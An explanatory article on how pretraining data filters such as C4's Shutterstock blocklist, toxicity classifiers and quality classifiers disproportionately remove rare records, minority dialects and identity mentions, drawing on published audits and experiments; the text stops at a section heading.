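# How data filters remove rare cases before a model is trained

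## How filters change a dataset, and why rare records are at risk

Developers of language and image models collect training data in bulk, mostly from the public web, and most of it never reaches the model. Before pretraining (the first and largest stage of training, which uses a very large general dataset), they run the data through a series of filters, which are automatic rules or classifiers that select which records to keep. Filters remove spam, broken text, repeated pages, pornography and personal details. They also remove records that developers didn't intend to remove, and those losses can fall hardest on tail cases, the kinds of record that are rare in the data, however important they are in use. A tail case might be a page in a minority dialect or the file of a patient with an uncommon diagnosis.

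Discussions of the problem often fail to separate three claims: that a filter removes a group unevenly, that the removal changes the model, and that the change causes harm in high-stakes use. Researchers can show uneven removal by counting each group's records before and after filtering. To show that the model changed, they need paired training, in which they train two otherwise identical models, one with the filter and one without. To show harm, they need evidence from real use, which is harder to get than the other two kinds of evidence.

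### From a web crawl to a training set

Most open text datasets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes one modern pipeline stage by stage. The pipeline starts with 200 billion documents, about 240 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), and ends with a training set called DCLM-Baseline.

A program first extracts the readable text from each page's HTML code. A language detector then scores each document for how English it looks, and the pipeline drops those below a threshold. The pipeline then applies hand-written rules, some of which drop pages that are very short or that repeat the same lines and phrases. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) describes another rule, which keeps a document only if it contains at least two occurrences of words from a list of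 eight, including "the", "of" and "with". Ordinary English prose passes this rule easily, but a dosage table or a list of species names may fail it.

Deduplication removes records that are identical or very similar to one already kept. Content filters are meant to remove offensive or dangerous material. They use either a blocklist, which is a list of words or sites that cause a document to be removed, or a toxicity classifier, which is a model that scores text for hateful, obscene or abusive content. A quality classifier scores documents by how much they resemble a reference set that its makers chose as examples of good text. Li and colleagues kept the top 10% by that score. When records describe people, as in hospital or school data, the data's custodians also anonymise them by deleting or masking a record, or values in it, when too few other records share the same traits.

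In Li and colleagues' figures, 19.9% of the documents remained after the language, site and rule filters, 13.7% after deduplication and 1.4% after the quality classifier (2.1% if one counts tokens, as Mohri and colleagues did). The team had good reason to accept these losses, because adding the quality classifier to the rules raised a 1.4-billion-parameter model's average score over 22 tests from 27.5 to 30.2, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

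### What a filter does to a group's share

Let p(x) be the share of the raw data made up of records of type x, and a(x) the chance that the filter keeps such a record. Let A be the overall retention rate, which is the average of a(x) over all the raw records. Records of type x then make up a share p(x)a(x)/A of the kept data. Summing over the types in a group shows that filtering multiplies the group's share of the data by the group's own retention rate divided by A.

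The formula applies equally to rare and common groups. A small group that passes a filter at a higher rate than average gains share, as a rare but well-edited technical subject may. But when a group passes at a lower rate than average at several stages, its losses compound because the ratios multiply.

In a hypothetical collection of one million records, 10,000 (1%) belong to one group. Three filters run in sequence. They keep 90%, 80% and 50% of the other records, but 70%, 60% and 25% of the group's.

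| | Group's records | All records | Kept at this stage, overall | Group's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | | 1.00% |
| After filter 1 | 7,000 | 898,000 | 89.8% | 0.78% |
| After filter 2 | 4,200 | 717,000 | 79.8% | 0.59% |
| After filter 3 | 1,050 | 357,450 | 49.9% | 0.29% |

The group has lost nine-tenths of its records and about 70% of its share of the dataset. Yet the overall retention rates are 89.8%, 79.8% and 49.9%, close to the 90%, 80% and 50% that an even pipeline would have produced. Across the whole pipeline, 35.7% of the records survive instead of 36%. If the filters had deleted the entire group, the figure would have been 35.6%. The overall retention rate is therefore useless for detecting this loss, which shows only in a figure for the slice in question (a subset of the data defined by topic, group, dialect, diagnosis or the like).

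Multiplying the filters' pass rates gives the share of data that survives a real pipeline only if each rate is measured on the records that reached that stage. Mohri and colleagues ran three of the DCLM filters separately on raw data. The English filter alone left 28.2% of the tokens, the repetition rule 45.3% and the common-words rule 50.4%. Multiplied together, those rates give 6.4%, yet the full set of rules, which includes these three and several more, left 13%. The product is too low because the filters remove some of the same pages. For example, a page in Turkish fails the English test and, for much the same reason, the common-words test.

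### Why rare records fail more often

Many filters discard unusual records. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, describe a widely used version in which the developer trains a small language model on the corpus, computes each document's perplexity (roughly, how badly the model predicts its words) and drops the documents farthest from the median. Their own variant needs much less computation. It looks only at how common a document's tokens are across the corpus, and drops documents whose average or spread on that measure is far from the median. To see how it handled a minority language, they mixed Chinese Wikipedia text into an English corpus and counted how much of it landed among the most extreme 10% of documents. When the volume of Chinese was 1% of the English volume, nearly all of it did. Once the proportion passed 20%, only about a tenth did, which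 is what random removal would give, even though the articles were the same kind of text.

Seo and colleagues present this as a merit. They argue that a model cannot learn Chinese from a small amount of Chinese text, so that text is noise. This seems fair for a developer who wants an English model on a fixed budget. But the rule is based only on frequency, so it would also apply to rare material that a model could use. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that removing outliers risks discarding "valuable minority data", such as a technical paper full of rare terms or text in minority languages.

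Filters that learn from examples are also weak on rare material because they trained on so little of it. The quality classifier behind DCLM-Baseline learned from about 400,000 documents. Half were positive examples, drawn from a collection of instructions and answers and from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. The other half were negative examples, sampled from web pages that had passed the rules. A dialect found on one in 10,000 of those pages would supply about 20 negative examples, and it would appear among the positives only if someone had written in it in one of the two positive sources. The resulting errors may not always cause rare text to be removed. Seo and colleagues point out that language models misjudge text unlike their training data, and that perplexity scores sometimes let repetitive junk through as valid.

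Rare records are also at risk because developers choose between filters by training a model on each candidate dataset and comparing average test scores. A topic that supplies one test question in a thousand can move such an average by a tenth of a point at most. Even the loss of a whole category of skill can go unnoticed in the average. In Seo and colleagues' comparison, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on a random half of the corpus averaged 5.78, and one trained on the half selected by perplexity filtering averaged 8.22. But the score on symbolic problem solving fell from 13.22 to 7.91. They suspect that the filter had removed small but useful amounts of mathematics and programming text. The drop is visible because they reported symbolic problem solving separately, as one of five categories. Test results are seldom reported separately for a dialect or a rare disease. Li and colleagues,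 who ranked filters mainly by averages, acknowledge that their tests leave out fairness, multilinguality and safety.

### What a model loses with them

Losing rare records matters mainly if models need them. The best-known argument that they do is in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019). Feldman wanted to explain why successful image classifiers fit nearly all their training labels, including those of atypical and mislabeled examples, when standard theory counts that as a fault.

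Feldman models each class as a mixture of subpopulations. The class "bird", for example, covers many species, photographed from many angles and in different surroundings. A few subpopulations are common and a great many are rare, so the distribution has a long tail. He assumes that a learner may be unable to predict well on a subpopulation until it has seen at least one example from it. In a dataset of n examples, many subpopulations appear exactly once. Feldman calls those with a true frequency of around 1/n atypical, and getting one right lowers the error on future data by an amount on the order of 1/n. Others, called outliers, are far rarer, and learning them barely reduces that error. A single example isn't enough to tell an atypical case from an outlier, so a learner can get the benefit of the atypical cases only by memorising the outliers too.

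Memorising has an exact meaning here. It is the probability that the trained model labels an example correctly, minus the probability that it would do so after training on the same data without that example. Feldman's main result, in its simplest form, is a lower bound:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of once-seen examples that the model gets wrong)

The factor τ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once. Feldman calculates it for a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 samples, τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the samples are the only one from their subpopulation. In a ten-class problem where the lowest achievable error is about 15%, a learner that fails to fit these samples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

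The argument about learning algorithms also applies to filters, because a filter followed by a learner is itself a learning algorithm acting on the raw data. The bound therefore covers the pair, and once the filter has deleted the only example of something, the learner can do no better than guess from the remaining data. *SoK* (2023), a survey of work on memorisation, restates the part of the argument that is a concern for data cleaning, which is that mislabelled or low-quality samples are statistically indistinguishable during training from useful samples of rare subpopulations.

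This argument has limits. The bound counts error on data that resembles the raw collection, including spam, which a model doesn't need to predict well. Feldman also assumes that an observed label is more likely right than wrong. Another survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), notes that memorising can do harm when errors are frequent, and that it is unclear how well the theoretical settings match more typical datasets. Raw web text contains many errors, which is the reason for filtering it.

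Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on images. They trained thousands of models on random 70% subsets of the data and, for each example, compared the models trained with it to those trained without it. This avoided retraining separately for every deleted example, which would have taken millions of runs. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the training examples had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Removing those lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random.

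The more telling result came from CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs in which one memorised training image clearly raised the accuracy on one test image. They found 1,015 pairs involving 888 test images, 774 of which each depended on a single training image. They then retrained without the training images in those pairs, which made up at most about 2% of the training set. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5% overall, and from 72.1% to 45.4% on the 888 affected images. Part of this drop is an artefact of the benchmark's construction, since the strongest pairs were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs taken together. But over 80% of the influences were weaker, and in most of those pairs the two images looked alike without coming from the same set of photographs. A later paper, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through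 Composition* (2025), argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model combine rare features.

For language models, the natural unit to count is a fact. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues took trivia questions and counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The count is rough. In a hand check of 300 such documents, a third contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Still, BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were some ten matching documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. The rare questions were probably not harder in themselves, because people who had the background text in front of them scored highest on those. Another web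 dataset would not easily fill the gaps, since the counts in five common datasets were closely correlated, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.97.

Kandpal and colleagues also ran an early form of paired training. They grouped questions by how many relevant documents a web corpus contained and chose 100 from each group. They then deleted all the documents relevant to those questions, about 30% of the corpus, and trained a second 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but hardly changed on those that had few, because the original model had already got most of those wrong.

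That result means that deleting a rare record does not always harm the model, because some facts are ones it would not have learned anyway. But real filters usually remove only some of the documents on a subject, which should do the most harm where accuracy rises steeply with the number of documents. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes an experiment that planted invented facts in the training data of 360-million-parameter models and varied the number of exposures. Accuracy rose quickly up to about 300 exposures and levelled off around 1,000. On that curve, cutting a fact from 3,000 exposures to 900 lowers accuracy only a little, while cutting it from 300 to 90 lowers it a good deal. The exact numbers will differ for other models. Frequency is not the only factor, either. *LMEnt* (2025) also tracks when in training a fact appears, and *Meta-memorization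 and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that rarer sequences, which tend to come up later in training, need fewer presentations.

Models newer than those of 2022 show the same dependence on frequency. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) confirms it for several models with open training data. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and relevant. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, a subject with about 1.2 million scholarly works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. The study is correlational, and it uses the number of published works as a proxy for how often a topic appears in the training data, which the researchers could not inspect.

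Longer reasoning does not seem to make up the difference. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models on 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Frontier models got only about 22–28% right in the most obscure tier, partly by lucky guessing. Low scores there are partly a result of the test's design, since Li sorted the questions by which models could answer them. But letting models reason at length helped in the middle tiers and not in the most obscure one. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. Search does help, at least in part, since Kandpal and colleagues found that a model with a search component depended much less on its pretraining documents. A gap that a filter leaves in the training data therefore matters less in a system that can search, provided the missing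 material is still available.

### Rare, important, deliberate, silent

Feldman's argument values a rare subpopulation by its frequency, so a case that arises once in 50,000 is worth one 50,000th of the accuracy score. That is reasonable for a benchmark. In a hospital, the same case might be a fatal drug interaction, and its weight then depends on the harm a mistake would do as well as on its frequency. Most rare records are not important in this way. A corrupted page with a unique string of symbols, for example, is as rare as anything on the web. A low retention rate for some tail case is therefore a reason to check what the filter removed, but not yet evidence of an important loss. Being important doesn't protect a record, though, because perplexity scores and duplicate checks don't measure the harm an error would do.

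Exclusions also differ in whether anyone intended them and whether a later user can detect them. Some are deliberate, as when developers drop pornography or a custodian masks a patient's file because nobody else in the county shares her diagnosis. An exclusion is silent if it leaves no documentation that would let a later user tell what is missing. Even a deliberate exclusion is silent if the people who chose it never write it down. A deliberate rule can also silently remove records it was not meant to exclude, as when a test for broken text removes dosage tables.

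People who later use a model often have difficulty finding out what the filters removed. Li and colleagues observed in 2024 that the makers of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, model families that anyone can download, had not published their training sets and described them only coarsely, if at all. A doctor who finds such a model weak on a rare disease cannot tell whether the web had little about it, whether a filter removed what there was, or whether the model was trained on the documents but failed to learn from them.

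## Blocklists and toxicity classifiers: the C4 web corpus and a 2026 audit

The best-documented blocklist in language-model training was used to build C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus. Google researchers made C4 from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl to train a language model called T5. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) describes their cleaning rules, most of which target broken or useless text. The team dropped pages with fewer than five sentences, pages with "lorem ipsum" placeholder text, and pages with a curly bracket, which is common in code and rare in prose. They also dropped every page containing any word on a public list of obscenities.

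### A list written for search suggestions

That list is *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012), from the stock photography company Shutterstock, which used it to keep words out of its search suggestions and recommendations. Shutterstock describes the contents as subjective and gives the test for including a word as "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" A crude list does little harm in that setting because users can still type a word that isn't suggested, whereas in C4 a single match deleted the whole page.

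In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) published C4 with and without the blocklist, so readers can see exactly what the list removed. It removed 30 million of 395 million documents (7.6%) and 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%), so the average removed document was over three times as long as the average remaining one (about 1,400 tokens against 430). A rule that removes any page containing a listed word would tend to do this, because a long page has more chances to contain one. If one word in 10,000 were on the list, and those words were scattered at random, the rule would remove about 4% of 400-word pages and about 39% of 5,000-word reports. Real words cluster by subject, so these last two percentages are only illustrative.

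The list includes "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs. A clinic's page on contraception, a judgment in a harassment case, a sex education lesson and a survivor's account of an assault may all need words that pornographers and abusers also use. The rule ignores the surrounding text that distinguishes these pages from pornography and abuse, so editing the list doesn't solve the problem. Taking a word off the list to keep the clinic's page would also let pornography through.

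The rule also misses abuse that avoids the listed words. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that a toxicity classifier still marked 5.75% of the documents in C4 as toxic. The classifier was probably wrong about some of those, but obscenities that are misspelled or contain asterisks do get past the list.

### What the list removed from C4

Dodge and colleagues first looked at the subjects of the deleted pages. They used an algorithm to sort a random sample of 100,000 pages into 50 clusters, based on each page's distinctive words. Only 16 clusters, holding 31% of the sampled pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care, so the list plainly deleted a good deal of ordinary writing on serious subjects. The remaining 69% of pages were not all deleted by mistake, however, since some of their clusters consisted of hate speech, which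 the developers also wanted to remove. A cluster's general subject also doesn't establish whether each page in it was acceptable.

The second analysis asked which identities the deleted pages mentioned. Dodge and colleagues searched for 22 patterns, such as "lesbian", "Muslim" and "European", and calculated the pointwise mutual information between each pattern and deletion:

PMI = log [ P(mentioned and deleted) / ( P(mentioned) × P(deleted) ) ]

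The measure is the logarithm of a ratio: the removal rate among pages that mention the identity, divided by the overall removal rate. It is zero if the list removes those pages at the overall rate. Terms for sexual orientations (lesbian, gay, heterosexual, homosexual and bisexual) had the highest values, and racial and ethnic terms scored lower.

A high value could just mean that pornographic sites use these words often. To check, the researchers read a random sample of 50 deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual. Several discussed same-sex marriage or relationships. So most of the deleted pages with these words seem to have been the kind the list was meant to remove, but a substantial minority were not. The sample is too small to conclude much more.

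The third analysis, on dialect, produced the most quoted numbers. Identifying the authors of web pages by race was neither feasible nor, in the researchers' view, ethical, so they used a statistical model that estimates how far a text resembles four varieties of English. The model had learned these from 60 million tweets, matched by location to US census data. Dodge and colleagues gave each document the variety with the highest probability and compared removal rates:

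| Variety of English assigned by the model | Removed by the blocklist |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

African American English was already rare before this step. By the formula in the previous section, a group that keeps 58% of its documents while the corpus keeps 92.4% ends up with 63% of its former share. In the finished corpus, the model classified 0.07% of documents as African American English and 97.8% as White-aligned English.

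Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, repeated the count with the same model and got a similar result. They found 447,032 African American English documents before the blocklist and 280,604 after it, a loss of 37%. More importantly, they checked the model's labels. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read C4 documents that the model had labeled as African American English. They found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts to which the model gave a probability between 50% and 60%, but in only 23.0% of those to which it gave 90% or more. Many of the others were lists of search terms or of rappers' names.

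The 42% is therefore a removal rate for pages that the model labels as African American English, and most of those pages probably aren't. The model also relies largely on vocabulary, and the blocklist contains at least one word characteristic of the dialect, a reclaimed form of a racial slur. A page can get the label because of the same word that gets it deleted, which would push the measured rate up. Still, Deas and colleagues found an effect in the same direction using a separate tool that detects 17 grammatical constructions, such as leaving out "is" in "he running". Every construction was less frequent in the version of C4 filtered with the blocklist. The omission of "is" declined more than most, so the blocklist also changed the mix of dialect forms that remained.

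Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists on web text. They also predicted that models trained without the removed text would work poorly on text by and about minorities. They had evidence that removal was uneven, but they trained no models to test this prediction.

### The 2026 audit

Five years later, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) compared the Shutterstock list with three other filters in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. They used an earlier survey, *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), to choose filters that are well documented and in common use. Hatebase is a list of slurs, mostly racist and misogynist. The Dolma filter is a small, fast classifier trained on online comments with toxicity labels. The makers of Dolma, an open dataset, used it to clean their data. HateBERT is a larger language model, further trained on posts from communities that Reddit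 had banned for abuse.

The team picked out sentences that mention a gender or nationality from about 103,000 English documents in a Common Crawl snapshot. They also included sentences that name a person and looked up that person's gender and birthplace in Wikidata, a public database. They then calculated how often each filter flagged sentences about each group.

| Filter | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
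|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the filters over-flag marginalised groups, but their rates for transgender people and women support this only for the Shutterstock list. Hatebase flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones, apparently because it has few slurs aimed at transgender people. The Dolma classifier showed little difference between transgender and cisgender people or between women and men, though it flagged 50.9% of sentences about people questioning their gender. HateBERT hardly flagged anything, so its even rates don't show how it would behave at a stricter setting. The audit also covered three guardrail models, which screen text while a chatbot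 is in use. Like the Shutterstock list, they flagged mentions of transgender people and women more often than mentions of cisgender people and men.

Stranisci and colleagues calculated the rates in the table only among sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so the table doesn't show that the Shutterstock list deletes three-quarters of what the web says about transgender people. Each rate also depends on what the other filters flagged. Suppose that two groups have 1,000 sentences each. The filters flag 100 from the first group, 77 of them through the blocklist, and 200 from the second, 97 of them through the blocklist. Among flagged sentences, the blocklist's rate is 77% for the first group and 48.5% for the second, although it flagged more of the second group's sentences. Comparing removal between groups requires including the unflagged sentences in the denominator.

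The published figures also don't quite fit that description of the sample. If every sentence had been flagged by at least one of the four filters, each group's four rates would add up to at least 100%. The rates for transgender mentions barely do, but those for cisgender mentions add up to 77.3%. Some sentences must have entered the comparison by another route or under a different threshold.

A higher flag rate is also not an error in itself. If a larger share of the sentences about transgender people came from pornography, a perfect pornography filter would flag more of them. Deciding whether the flags were mistaken takes human judgment. For the audit, two linguistics students read 500 sentences and said whether they would remove each one, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of losing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the content that the filters had flagged. For example, the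 Dolma classifier flagged as toxic a description of how doctors scrape a wart to examine it. A student wanted to keep it because people with warts would otherwise lose health information.

The 88.5% does not measure the filters' error rate in normal use, because the team chose the 500 sentences to include extra cases on which the automated systems disagreed. Filters are more likely to be wrong on those than on text that every system flags. The students gave the same answer 85% of the time, but both said "keep" so often that they would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.46, which is usually considered moderate. The students' standards were also more permissive than many developers' would be. For example, the sentences marked for keeping included an advertisement for call girls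 in Hyderabad, on the grounds that removing it might leave sex workers unrepresented. The results are broken down by filter, not by the group mentioned, so they don't show whether the filters mistakenly flagged sentences about transgender people or women more often.

The students also found material that the filters should perhaps have caught. They marked 41 sentences for removal because the sentences treated sex workers as commodities, including an advertisement that all four filters had passed.

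### How annotators' judgments get into classifiers

A toxicity classifier, unlike a blocklist, can use the surrounding text, but it learns what counts as toxic from examples that people have labelled, and it can pick up their misjudgments. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, traced how this happens with dialect. They studied two collections of tweets, of about 25,000 and 100,000, that paid annotators had labelled for hate and abuse. They estimated each tweet's dialect with the same model that Dodge and colleagues later used on C4. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely it was to be labelled "offensive" in the first collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the second (0.35).

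The team then trained a classifier on each collection. Among new tweets that annotators had not considered offensive, the first classifier wrongly marked 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in White-aligned English. The second wrongly marked 26.0% and 4.5% of non-abusive tweets in the two dialects as abusive. Yet the first classifier was more accurate overall on African American English (94.3%) than on White-aligned English (87.5%). This can happen when annotators have labelled most of a group's tweets offensive, because a classifier that applies that label too readily will still usually match theirs. A developer who compared only accuracy across dialects would have missed the difference in false alarms.

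African American English tweets could get higher toxicity ratings because the labels are wrong or because the tweets are more offensive. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, but acknowledged that they could not verify this. They also had workers rate 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with five ratings per tweet in each. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third received instructions to consider the author's likely race. On a scale from 0 (could not offend anyone) to 1 (could offend someone), African American English tweets averaged 0.55 in the first group and 0.44 in the other two. Since the text was the same, part of the original rating came from what annotators didn't know about the speaker. Some of the drop may instead reflect a wish not to seem prejudiced, as the researchers note, and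 three-quarters of the workers were white.

The problem extended beyond those two collections. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same bias in classifiers trained on each of five sets of labelled tweets. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that ratings also vary with annotators' identities and beliefs. On anti-Black text, scores from Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google's sister company Jigsaw, matched the ratings of annotators with more racist beliefs better than those of other annotators.

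Correct labels can mislead a classifier too. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) explains how this happened with Perspective. Most of the training comments that mentioned a race, religion or gender were toxic, because people often bring up these identities to attack them. The classifier therefore learned to treat identity terms as signs of toxicity. In August 2017 it gave "I am a woman" twice the toxicity score of "I am a man". Jigsaw later improved it considerably, but *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) still found that it gave 0.80, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a machine-written passage recommending a city for a gay and lesbian weekend break.

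The threshold determines which text such a score removes from a dataset. According to *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Perspective's documentation recommends a threshold between 0.3 and 0.9, depending on the user's goals, and removing text that scores above it. The weekend break example would be kept at 0.9 and removed at 0.7.

Toxicity classifiers are particularly weak on harmless uses of words that are rare in their training data. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) discusses HateCheck, a set of test sentences in which the same word appears in hateful and harmless uses. The four classifiers in the original HateCheck tests handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, but they were right only about 18% to 40% of the time on harmless uses of slurs by the people those slurs once targeted. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that the classifiers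 had seen plenty of friendly swearing in training but little friendly use of slurs. If so, toxicity classifiers have the same problem as quality classifiers, which do worse on rare text because they have seen too few examples of it.

### Why developers still filter, and what they use now

Developers still have reasons to filter web text. The C4 blocklist removed a great deal of pornography and hate speech. When Deas and colleagues had readers judge texts labelled as African American English, the readers found more that was inappropriate or reinforced stereotypes in the version without the blocklist. Even after filtering, they considered 28.9% of the texts inappropriate for a model to generate and 24.5% stereotyping, although they agreed very little with one another on either question. Keeping all the text in a dialect therefore doesn't guarantee that its speakers are represented well. Filtering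 can also help the model. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports that removing toxic sentences reduced measured bias in small models more than removing the same number of other sentences did. Crawlers also collect material that is part of a crime, such as phishing pages.

Word lists also remain in use because they take little computation. *From Data to Device* (Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline for a small German and English model that still uses the Shutterstock list, in both languages, but deletes a document only if listed words make up more than 0.5% of it. A 1,000-word article on contraception can therefore contain five listed words and pass this filter. In an example from one Common Crawl snapshot, this step removed about 0.9% of the documents that reached it, against 7.6% for the C4 rule. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the German pipeline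 had already dropped most documents for other reasons.

A ratio protects a document that uses a listed word in passing. It gives less protection to one whose subject or dialect requires the word repeatedly, and a page of fewer than 200 words still fails on a single match. The ratio may therefore affect short documents such as forum posts most, whereas the any-word rule most affected long ones. Gold and colleagues give no removal rates by topic, dialect or group, so it remains unknown whether the ratio is fairer in practice.

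Their pipeline also removes whole sites, using a public list of addresses covering categories such as adult content, malware and phishing. In the same example, this removed 1.1% of the documents that reached the filter. A site list ignores vocabulary, so it can drop a pornographic site and keep a clinic's. But it also removes the harmless pages of a listed site, and its fairness depends on who compiled it and how they categorised, say, a forum for gay teenagers. Gold and colleagues don't report what kinds of site the list removed.

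Some developers have used commercial classifiers instead. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) notes that DeepMind filtered the data for its Gopher model with Google's SafeSearch, and that Google used a version of Perspective to tag part of the data for PaLM 2. Tagging leaves the text in the dataset, so a biased score doesn't remove it. Dodge and colleagues could rerun a public word list to find out what it excluded, but outsiders can't do this with a closed classifier.

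The evidence on dialect suggests that learned classifiers may be no more even-handed than blocklists. Deas and colleagues ran 16 newer filters, including language, toxicity and quality classifiers, on web documents that the dialect model had assigned with at least 80% probability to African American or White-aligned English. Thirteen of the 16 gave the African American English documents average scores that made removal more likely. As already described, this comparison is weakened because most documents with such a high probability may not be in the dialect at all. It also compares average scores, and the gap in removals would depend on each developer's threshold. The audit by Stranisci and colleagues is more favourable to Dolma's classifier, but only on mentions of certain groups and in a sample selected by the filters themselves.

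Newer and larger models may not close the gap by themselves. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for the company Tuteliq, tested five open moderation systems, from a keyword list to two recent guard models, in 11 languages. Like pretraining filters, these systems must tell harmful text from harmless text that looks like it. They did worse than individual native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. The more capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and Hindi written in Roman letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew.

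## Quality classifiers: what they keep and what their scores measure

Quality classifiers remove text that scores lower than other text, and they usually remove much more than blocklists and toxicity classifiers, which target text that somebody considers offensive. The classifier behind DCLM-Baseline discarded about nine-tenths of the documents that reached it. A quality classifier estimates how much a page resembles a set of examples, so the choice of examples strongly affects whose text is kept. It cannot directly check whether the page is accurate, useful or well written.

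### How developers build a quality classifier

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*. The developer starts with a reference set and a much larger body of web text. The paper's reference sets ranged from 2,250 school science questions to 6.3 million documents about mathematics. A program turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers (384 in this case) arranged so that similar texts get similar lists.

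The developer then takes equal numbers of documents from the two collections and fits a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Fitting adjusts the weights so that reference documents score as close to 1 as possible and web documents as close to 0. Finally, the developer scores a sample of the web text, finds the score that only the top 10% (for example) exceed, and discards every web document that scores below it.

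The negative examples are ordinary web pages that nobody has judged to be bad, and some of them are good. The classifier learns whatever distinguishes these pages from the reference set, which might be accuracy or clear writing but might equally be subject matter, length or formatting.

OpenAI's filter for GPT-3, which *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes, used features based on word counts instead of embeddings. Its reference set combined Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. OpenAI also replaced the fixed cut-off with a random one. For each page, a program drew a number from a Pareto distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare, and kept the page if that number was greater than 1 minus the page's score s. With the function OpenAI used, this works out as

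P(keep) = (2 − s)^−α

where a larger α makes the filter stricter. OpenAI set α to 9. A page with a score of 1 was then certain to stay in, a page with 0.9 had a 42% chance, a page with 0.5 had a 2.6% chance, and a page with 0 had one chance in 512. The purpose was to "still include some documents that were out of distribution", meaning unlike the reference set.

*The Pile* (2021) describes an open dataset built with a similar filter and gives the share of web pages the filter kept at each setting. The middle column below follows from the formula.

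| α | Chance of keeping a page that scores 0 | Share of all pages kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 58.9% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 23.9% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 12.4% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 6.0% |

The Pile uses a setting of 3. If all of a group's pages scored near 0, a filter at OpenAI's setting of 9 would keep 0.2% of them, compared with 6.0% of the collection as a whole. The group's share of the data would therefore fall to about 3% of its original level. A fixed cut-off would remove the group completely.

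Some newer classifiers learn from grades instead of a reference set. For FineWeb-Edu, a widely used open dataset, a large language model graded sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, following written criteria. A much smaller model then learned to reproduce the grades, because running the large one on an entire web crawl would cost too much. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, note that the small model takes in at most 512 tokens (a few hundred words). It therefore cannot process a long report all at once.

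### Whose pages score low

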